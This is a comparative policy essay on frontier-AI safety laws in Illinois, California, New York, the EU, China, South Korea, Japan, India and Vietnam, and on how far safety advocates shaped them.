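
### Illinois brings back the audit

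The Illinois law, SB 315, also copies most of its definitions and duties from SB 53. Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored it. Didech had earlier proposed combining frontier safety with child protection in one bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. Scott Wisor, policy director of the Secure AI Project, helped shape SB 315, according to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

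From January 2028, Illinois requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with its AI safety law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as the state Senate first passed it, also bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and bars the company from making the auditor's payment depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. The company must publish a redacted report within 30 days and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

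TechNet objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgments without any national standard for AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless supported the bill. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's opposition to state laws on AI.

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 less than two years earlier. Its representative told Illinois senators that aligned state laws could create a national direction in the absence of a federal law. Three similar state laws also cost less to comply with than three different ones, and the audit is less threatening to companies than it sounds. Wisor pointed out that it checks whether a company followed its own framework, so a company could follow a weak plan, pass the audit and still release something dangerous.

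### The European duties for powerful models

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act regulated particular uses of AI and had no rules for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute began pressing for such rules that year. Governments and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations, with much more urgency after ChatGPT was released. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties with self-regulation. The French developer Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha had lobbied against strict rules. The compromise of December 2023 set light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk".

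The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can designate other models. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents without undue delay.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can meet the Act's duties. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants. The lead experts included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI and Yoshua Bengio, so people concerned with catastrophic risk helped write the European rules too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still meet the duties another way.

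The duties applied from August 2025, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, note, but the Commission could impose fines only from August 2026. The four laws compare as follows:

| Subject | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Training computation** | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵, or by designation |
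| **Revenue threshold for the strictest duties** | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| **Safety framework** | Published | Published | Published, from January 2028 | Required by the code |
| **Incident reports** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| **Whistleblowers** | Protected | No new protection | Protected | Protected by a general EU directive |
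| **Outside checks** | Company describes its use of them | Company describes its use of them | Yearly audit, from January 2028 | Outside evaluation under the code, with exceptions |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **In effect from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | August 2025 |

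The European Union could fine a developer with $10 billion in revenue about $300 million, a hundred times the highest American penalty for a single violation. In the three states, such a company will probably worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

### The safety framework traced backwards

The main duty in all three state laws is to publish a safety framework. Illinois and New York took the wording from California's SB 53. According to the committee's analysis, SB 53 drew on SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the working group's report. SB 1047 required "safety and security protocols", which THE Journal described as similar to those that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already used.

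Anthropic had published the first such document, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required, and committed the company to pause if a model reached a level before its safeguards were in place. The idea came largely from ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI published its own version in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

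The British government had also pushed companies to publish their policies before the Bletchley summit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments persuaded sixteen companies to promise safety frameworks with thresholds for severe risks. Chinese companies later imitated the text of these commitments. Wiener introduced SB 1047 three months before the Seoul summit, so the bill can't have originated in the commitments made there, but both drew on the company policies of 2023.

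At Seoul, the companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 53 does not include that pledge and only requires a company to explain how it reviews the risks when deciding on a release. If a company commits in its framework to stopping, the state can punish it for breaking that commitment, but the company can also change the framework and publish its reasons within 30 days.

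The American threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers of models above that threshold to report their safety tests to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The state laws therefore restored part of a federal duty, so they look less like an invention of advocates in Sacramento. But researchers at RAND, a think tank that received large grants from a foundation concerned with catastrophic risk, reportedly helped with the order itself.

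### Who advised the safety institutes

Western governments had little ability to test advanced models when the companies wrote their first scaling policies. In April 2023 Britain announced a £100 million taskforce. The chair it appointed, Ian Hogarth, was an investor who had just published an essay urging a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". Bengio and Paul Christiano sat on the taskforce's advisory board. The taskforce worked with the Center for AI Safety and with ARC Evals, which was part of Christiano's research center. It became the AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit.

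The United States announced its own institute inside the federal standards agency the same week, and Christiano became its head of AI safety in April 2024. The two institutes are the clearest case of safety advocates moving into government, and without them neither would very likely have had the same staff and research program. But Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead the world on AI safety, so his government might well have created some testing body anyway.

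Neither institute got the power to block a release, and both depend on companies' cooperation for early access to models. They helped the California opposition in one respect, when Newsom's veto message cited the American institute's work as an example of the evidence-based approach that SB 1047 lacked. Both governments have since removed "safety" from the names, so the British body is now the AI Security Institute and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

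### Which of these duties bind companies in China

China requires more paperwork from AI companies than any American state does, but little of it concerns catastrophic risk:

| Duty | Binding counterpart in China |
|---|---|
| **Published framework for catastrophic risks** | None. TC260's framework is guidance, and the company pledges are voluntary |
| **Report on each new model** | Partial. Companies file public services before release, but the filings deal with content and data, and most of the information stays secret |
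| **Incident reports** | Partial. Companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents, often within hours, and illegal content, but no rule singles out loss of control or models that deceive their developers |
| **Whistleblower protection** | None specific to AI. The filing rules make a named employee answer for the algorithm instead |
| **Independent audits** | Partial. Audits are compulsory for the handling of personal data, not for the safety of models |

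Chinese officials can keep a chatbot off the market until they are satisfied with it, a power similar to the release bans that failed in California and New York. The European Commission comes closer to this than the American states do, since it can restrict or withdraw a model that poses a serious systemic risk in Europe. China uses its stronger power to control political speech, while the American states rely on publication and reporting requirements to address the larger danger.

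### Would the laws have come without the advocates?

The best argument that advocates were necessary is that nothing else explains the timing. A news app, a face-swapping video and a magazine article about riders prompted the Chinese rules. SB 1047 had no such trigger, because no AI system had killed anywhere near fifty people. Somebody had to persuade legislators to act on a danger that hadn't materialized, and the record shows that advocates did so and supplied much of the text. After Newsom vetoed the bill, two of its three sponsors also sponsored the next one, and the Secure AI Project continued its work in Illinois after California.

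Audit requirements provide the strongest evidence that advocates mattered. Trade groups disliked these requirements, which disappeared from California's SB 53 and the final New York law. An audit requirement did become law in Illinois, where an advocate helped shape the bill. Without the advocates, Illinois would probably have copied SB 53 unchanged, if it had passed anything.

The evidence is thinner for New York. Bores had technical training and a grievance about the White House commitments, and might have written a bill without advocates. But Hochul replaced most of his text with California's, so the final law depends on SB 53 and the people who produced it. The three state laws are therefore closer to one success for advocacy, copied twice, than to three independent successes.

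Critics of the necessity claim can point out that these places had access to the companies in common, as well as advocates. A handful of American firms train most of the leading closed models, which gives legislators an obvious group to regulate and consult. Development in China is more dispersed. Jernite, Chen and colleagues, in *China's AI Policies*, count 15 Chinese organizations and 4 American ones that have published an original model with at least 250 billion parameters since the start of 2025, though this leaves out the closed models in which American companies specialize. Concentration may well have made the laws easier to write. That advantage can't depend on where the companies have their headquarters, because Illinois has no leading frontier developer and the EU has at most one.

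Another objection comes from Anthropic, which wrote in its letter supporting SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". If so, the advocates won something the companies had already conceded. This fits which measures survived, since the requirement to publish a framework placed little burden on the leading developers and passed everywhere, while release bans and most audit requirements failed. But Anthropic also warned in the letter that without a law, competition could tempt companies to cut back their safety programs. The practice of publishing a framework also came partly from ARC Evals and from safety researchers inside the companies, several of whom had been part of the same small field for years. Advocates who persuaded a company to adopt their idea in 2023 are still relevant to a law that copied it from the company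 in 2025.

The last reply is that incidents or public opinion would have produced similar laws eventually. Transformer cites a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers supported RAISE. In 2026 Didech told Illinois legislators about a mass shooting that he said AI had inspired and an attack on a water utility that used AI, and the Hugging Face break-in happened shortly after they voted. Some law would probably have passed, but it might have been a different one, because legislators reacting to a scandal tend to regulate the harm in the news. After the deaths of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, California passed SB 243, which requires referrals to crisis services but sets no thresholds for help with biological weapons. A break-in by AI agents would more likely lead to incident reports and security rules than to a published plan for every kind of catastrophe.

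Public support also had much less effect elsewhere. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Britain has the best-known safety institute, one of the world's densest communities of safety advocates, and Google DeepMind, yet it relies on existing regulators and voluntary cooperation. Advocates therefore seem to need a legislator who will take up their text and an executive who will sign it. They had both in California in 2025. Without the advocates, SB 53 would probably have remained a smaller bill about whistleblowers and public computing. The European duties would have been more likely to pass without them, because governments and the Parliament were already rewriting a general AI law when ChatGPT appeared, though the rules for systemic risk might then have included less about loss of control.

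## AI laws in South Korea, Japan, India and Vietnam

South Korea, Japan and Vietnam passed national AI laws between December 2024 and December 2025, and India amended its internet rules to require labels on synthetic media. None of these countries has a community of safety advocates like those in London or the San Francisco Bay Area. Three of them are democracies. Vietnam is a one-party state like China, so comparing the two helps separate what is peculiar to China from what one-party rule might produce elsewhere.

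| | South Korea | Japan | India | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main measure** | AI Basic Act | AI Promotion Act | Amended internet rules, plus voluntary AI guidelines | Law on Artificial Intelligence |
| **Who led the work** | Legislators, then the Ministry of Science and ICT | Cabinet Office | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| **In force since** | 22 January 2026 | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 (rules) | 1 March 2026 |
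| **Compulsory labels** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Special duties for the most powerful models** | Yes, from 10²⁶ operations | No | No | No |

### South Korea's law and its computing threshold

The Korean Act combines 19 bills by different legislators. Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that the science committee approved the text unanimously in November 2024. The National Assembly passed it on 26 December with strong support from both main parties, according to Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, although President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law that month and the Assembly had impeached him. Since so many legislators had proposed bills and there was so little opposition, Korea would almost certainly have passed some AI law without any one of those legislators.

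Korean legislators had been working on such a law for years. A subcommittee approved an earlier version in February 2023, but it expired when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024. Promoting industry was a large part of their motive. The Act supports research, data centers and start-ups, and its first article lists "national competitiveness" alongside human rights.

Companies have extra duties if their AI could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in areas such as drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loans. They must plan how to protect users, make sure a person can intervene, and document what they have done. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users they are dealing with AI and mark the output. Deepfakes need a label that people will notice, while a machine-readable mark is enough for most other material.

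Article 32 adds safety duties for AI trained with an exceptional amount of computing, and the Science Ministry set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Operators may have to manage risks over a system's whole life cycle and report to the government on how they do it, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The ministry's draft safety notice also added risk-based criteria for which systems qualify (Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes both tests).

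President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same figure, and so do the American state laws. The threshold is high. By the usual estimate, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 9 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth of the threshold. The safety duties therefore probably affect foreign developers more than Korean ones. Another provision requires large foreign companies such as OpenAI and Google to appoint a representative in Korea, as Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported.

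South Korea's government deliberately made enforcement weak. A company can be fined only if it ignores an order to correct a violation, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,300), according to a news report quoted in Slashdot's *South Korea Launches Landmark Laws To Regulate AI*. That is about a fiftieth of California's maximum. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). Min criticizes the weak enforcement in an opinion piece titled *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*.

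Even so, in December 2025 the ministry rejected companies' calls to suspend the duties and kept its decree largely as drafted (Yoo, 2025, *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*). It had published a draft in September and opened a revised version for 40 days of public comment in November. The ministry said the draft already reflected the opinions of industry, civic groups and experts, according to Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. Comments focused on definitions, transparency, safety duties and high-impact AI.

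One Western group did take part in this debate, but as a critic of the law's safeguards. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favors light regulation of technology, called the labeling rule and the computing threshold blunt and argued that Korea should instead regulate what AI systems do. The number of Western organizations active in a country would therefore be a poor measure of the pressure for safeguards there.

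### The Seoul summit and three safety institutes

South Korea and Britain held the second AI safety summit in Seoul in May 2024, seven months before the Act passed. Two Korean companies, Naver and Samsung Electronics, were among the sixteen that promised to publish safety frameworks. Yoon announced at the summit that Korea would create its own AI safety institute. The institute opened that November inside a state electronics laboratory, one day after the science committee approved the bill.

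South Korea very probably set up the institute because it was hosting the summit. It was inviting other governments to build a network of such bodies and would have looked odd without one of its own. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* explains that the Act then gave the institute a legal basis. The institute, which began as a president's diplomatic promise, therefore no longer depends on that president.

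The summit's effect on Article 32 is harder to judge. The timing is consistent with an influence, and Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, told reporters that Korea was starting from "the most basic level of global consensus", which suggests that officials were watching other governments. But the companies at Seoul promised to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and did not agree on an amount of computing. Korean officials could have taken the 10²⁶ figure from the American order without hosting the summit. Most likely, the summit made catastrophic risk a normal subject for a Korean law, and the figure came from the United States.

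If so, Western safety advocates contributed indirectly. Some had advised the British government on its institute, and others had reportedly helped with the American order. The dates can't show whether any of them also spoke to Korean legislators. Their influence isn't needed to explain the rules on labels, hiring or medical devices, since the Assembly was already working on an AI law before the first summit.

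Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024, before the Seoul summit, so the summit can't have been the cause. The British and American institutes, announced the previous November, are more plausible models. Japan also had its own reason to take part, having led the G7 talks on rules for advanced AI in 2023. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) begins its list of Japanese policies with principles for "human-centric" AI from 2019, which are older than any of the institutes.

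India's government announced its AI safety institute in January 2025, at the same event where it presented its plan for an Indian language model. It gave the work to a network of universities and other research bodies. India adopted the name and general format of the first such institute, which Britain had created out of concern about loss of control, but its announcement did not mention that concern.

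### Japan's law without fines

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025. The OECD says parliament acted because Japan had fallen behind in developing and using AI and because the public was worried about the risks. The first reason shaped most of the text. According to White & Case's *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law*, the act sets policies and principles but contains no monetary penalties or detailed prohibitions like the European Union's.

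The Japanese government can still put some pressure on a company. According to Prabhakar and colleagues, it can issue guidance, request information and publish its findings. That might work on a bank or a carmaker that depends on its reputation in Japan, but a foreign developer with few Japanese customers would have much less to lose.

The Act also requires the government to adopt a national AI plan. The Cabinet approved the first one in December 2025, and Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2026) report that it was a response to slow adoption and delayed investment. The government revised it seven months later. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *AI Basic Plan* (2026) has one section on leadership in AI governance and another on building a society that runs on AI. In July 2026 the government also decided to set up a council to overhaul the legal frameworks for AI, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch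 AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026). But the government saw the overhaul as urgent because of population decline and the need for AI in fields such as elderly care, so it could remove obstacles to AI as easily as it adds safeguards.

Japan's example counts against the idea that contact with the AI safety field leads governments to impose binding duties on companies. Japan has had a testing institute longer than Korea, belongs to the same international network and helped to write international principles for advanced AI, yet it chose not to bind companies. Officials who want domestic developers to catch up may expect binding duties to hold those developers back more than a testing institute would.

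### India's labels and the three-hour deadline

A deepfake video that circulated in November 2023 put synthetic media on the Indian government's agenda. It showed the face of the actress Rashmika Mandanna on another woman's body. Prime Minister Narendra Modi warned publicly about deepfakes, and the IT ministry reminded platforms of their existing duty to remove impersonations. The scandal resembled the Chinese face-swap scandal of 2019, although India took more than two years to follow its warnings with a labeling rule.

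In the meantime the ministry briefly tried something much closer to China's pre-release approval. In February 2024 a minister accused Google of breaking Indian law because its Gemini chatbot had given an unflattering answer about Modi. A week later the ministry advised platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering unreliable or insufficiently tested AI models to Indian users. Evidently a democratic government can also want control over a chatbot's political answers. Public opposition from start-ups and investors led the ministry to drop the permission requirement within two weeks, while China's survived and grew stricter in practice.

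The ministry published a draft labelling rule in October 2025 and the final version on 10 February 2026. Parliament did not have to pass a new law because the ministry already had the necessary powers under the Information Technology Act of 2000 (Bar and Bench, *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content, takedown timelines reduced*). Platforms had ten days to prepare, according to Obhan's *India's New Deepfake Regulation*.

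India's rule requires synthetic audio, images and video to carry a clear label and permanent metadata (Business Today's *Govt tightens rules on AI-generated content, mandates labels and faster takedowns* (2026) quotes the definition). Unlike the Chinese rules, it does not cover ordinary AI-written text. Like China, India has put its labels into a package for controlling online content. The same amendment gives platforms three hours to take down unlawful content once it is flagged, and expands their duty to detect such content themselves, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, warned that the deadline would encourage platforms to censor hastily.

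For everything else, India relies on existing law and voluntary guidelines, which the IT ministry released in November 2025. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, drafted the guidelines and saw no need for a separate AI law at that point. The committee listed loss of control as a risk, along with deepfakes, discrimination and threats to national security, but only recommended that companies manage these risks.

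### How Vietnam dropped the European rules for powerful models

Vietnam drafted and passed its AI law in less than four months. In late August 2025, the government asked the Ministry of Science and Technology to draft it, and the ministry published a text in late September. The National Assembly passed the final version on 10 December, with 429 of the 434 participating deputies in favor. The science minister, Nguyen Manh Hung, argued in a speech that legislation was lagging behind the technology, but also described AI as a source of productivity and technological autonomy (Hanoi Times, *Vietnam moves to ban harmful AI systems over safety risks*). He cited no Vietnamese deepfake scandal in arguing for the law. Vietnam had passed a broader law on the digital industry, with a few provisions on AI, only that June.

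The September draft followed the European AI Act closely. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* shows that it even included the European category of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Developers of such models would have had to test them by trying to make them misbehave, secure them against attack and report incidents. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied in Brussels for rules on general-purpose models, so the Vietnamese bill contained an idea that Western safety advocates had promoted, probably without any of them lobbying in Vietnam.

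By 25 November, a new draft of Vietnam's AI law had cut the duties for general-purpose models, according to *Vietnam's new draft AI law eases compliance burdens for foreign firms* (Dinh, 2025). The ministry had also removed requirements for foreign providers to register and to store data in Vietnam. The final law treats general-purpose models as something for the state to develop, especially in Vietnamese and minority languages. The implementing decree classifies AI systems by risk but leaves out models unless they form part of a particular system, as index.vn's *Classification of AI system risk levels into high, medium and low* explains.

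These changes suited foreign developers, who may or may not have asked for them. Vietnam also wanted its own models and may not have wanted to burden the companies it hoped would build them. The ministry had copied the systemic-risk duties from a foreign text, and they had no obvious supporters in Vietnam. An advocate like the one who worked on the Illinois audit might have saved part of the Vietnamese clause, though New York's advocates failed to save their release ban.

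The duties that survived are still considerable. The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets up the following procedure:

1. The provider decides whether its system is high, medium or low risk. A system is medium risk if people might not realize that they are dealing with AI.
2. The provider notifies the ministry of a high-risk or medium-risk system before putting it into service.
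3. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment. For some systems on the prime minister's list, a registered outside body has to do it, while other providers may assess themselves.
4. After a serious incident, developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can order a suspension or recall themselves.

Vietnam's law defines serious incidents to include events likely to cause significant damage to property or cybersecurity, even if nobody has been hurt yet. If the AI system involved operated in Vietnam, a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably qualify more easily than it would in California. The provision could cover some accidents involving frontier models, although it was not written for them.

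The decree has applied since 1 May 2026 and the list of high-risk systems since 15 August. Morrison Foerster count 46 entries on the list, and existing systems have until March or September 2027 to comply. The sectors include health care, banking, transport and the courts, as well as ethnic and religious affairs (Nguyen, 2026, *List of high-risk artificial intelligence systems promulgated*).

### Whose wording the laws follow

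Comparing the texts is a rough way to separate borrowed provisions from local ones. The phrases quoted below from the Korean law come from *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET.

| Subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning of "AI"** | Korea: "learning, reasoning, perception, judgment, and understanding of language" | Vietnam: "learning, reasoning, perception, judgment, and natural language understanding" |
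| **Meaning of "AI system"** | EU: "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Vietnam: "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| **Marking AI output** | EU: "marked in a machine-readable format" | Vietnam: "marked in a machine-readable format" |
| **Labels on works of art** | EU: must not "hamper the display or enjoyment of the work" | Vietnam: "no obstruction to the display, performance, or enjoyment of the work" |
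| **What an AI system produces** | OECD, 2019: "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" | Korea: "predictions, recommendations, and decisions that affect the real and virtual environment" |

The list of five mental abilities in the same order and the exception for works of art are too specific to match by coincidence. Exact matches in English wording are weaker evidence, because translators sometimes choose familiar phrases. Viet Nam News' *Vietnam's National Assembly passes first-ever law on artificial intelligence* (2025) supports this reading, describing safeguards drawn from European and Korean models and support for industry similar to Japan's. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* more bluntly describes many of the concepts as "lifted" from the EU.

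Other parts of these laws look local. Vietnam requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national infrastructure. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the organization using it must still compensate the victim. Vietnam's law also bans fake content that could seriously endanger national security or social order. That ban would fit easily into a Chinese regulation, but a one-party government would hardly need China's example to adopt it. South Korea uses its own statutes on subjects like energy and drinking water to define high-impact areas. India's three-hour deadline is part of a set of internet rules that the country has been amending since 2021.

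Vietnam's label rule is the most surprising case of borrowing, because it follows the EU's model rather than that of China, a neighbor that also has a communist government. Like the EU's rule, it makes the provider responsible for the machine-readable mark and the organization publishing the content responsible for the visible notice. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Mandatory labels required for AI-generated content* lists exemptions for work such as spelling correction, translation and technical edits that don't change the meaning. It describes no equivalent of China's requirement that platforms check every upload.

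### Democracies and one-party states

Both democracies and one-party states commonly require labels on AI-generated content. South Korea, India and Vietnam require them, as do China, the EU and California. Japan, a democracy, does not, so a country's type of government doesn't predict whether it will have a label rule. Countries almost everywhere have reasons to require labels, because voters dislike being fooled, celebrities dislike being impersonated, and governments dislike rumors. No country in this group needed a campaign about catastrophic risk to recognize these problems.

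The political systems differ more in what happens after a rule is in place. Korean legislators proposed nine amendments to the AI Basic Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026 (안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). A member of the governing party wanted to exempt simple edits such as color correction from the labeling requirement. An opposition member wanted developers to provide the machine-readable mark and service companies the visible one, much as in Europe. Another bill would extend the rules on high-impact AI to systems that assign work to employees. In November a lawyer speaking in Seoul complained that it was still unclear which companies had which duties, and who would compensate people harmed by an AI agent (김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Vietnam's final law dropped a proposal for an independent national AI committee and left supervision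 with the government.

Of the four countries, only South Korea has binding duties aimed at the most powerful AI models. It had hosted a safety summit and used an American threshold, which fits the idea that such duties need a foreign precedent. But a precedent was clearly not enough in Vietnam, where the ministry removed the European text from its own draft. Having a safety institute was not enough in Japan or India either. South Korea might also have acted because it has stronger technology companies than Vietnam or a more active legislature than Japan, and four countries are too few to rule out these explanations.

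One of the Korean amendments may soon provide a better test. On 3 August 2026 Kim Sung-won, an opposition legislator, and nine colleagues proposed letting the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. They argued that powerful new models had made such threats real and that the existing law did not adequately address them. Their argument is based on what the models can do rather than on a summit or a foreign law. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that in November the presidential council on AI strategy decided to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before writing new ones. That decision should help a proposal of this kind.

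The South Korean government is unlikely to go as far as many Western safety advocates would like. In September the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, rejected slowing down because he thought a country still catching up was in a completely different position from one already ahead. 박 (2026) reported in *배경훈 부총리 "AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지* that Bae wanted Korea to accelerate AI research and use but have brakes that work.
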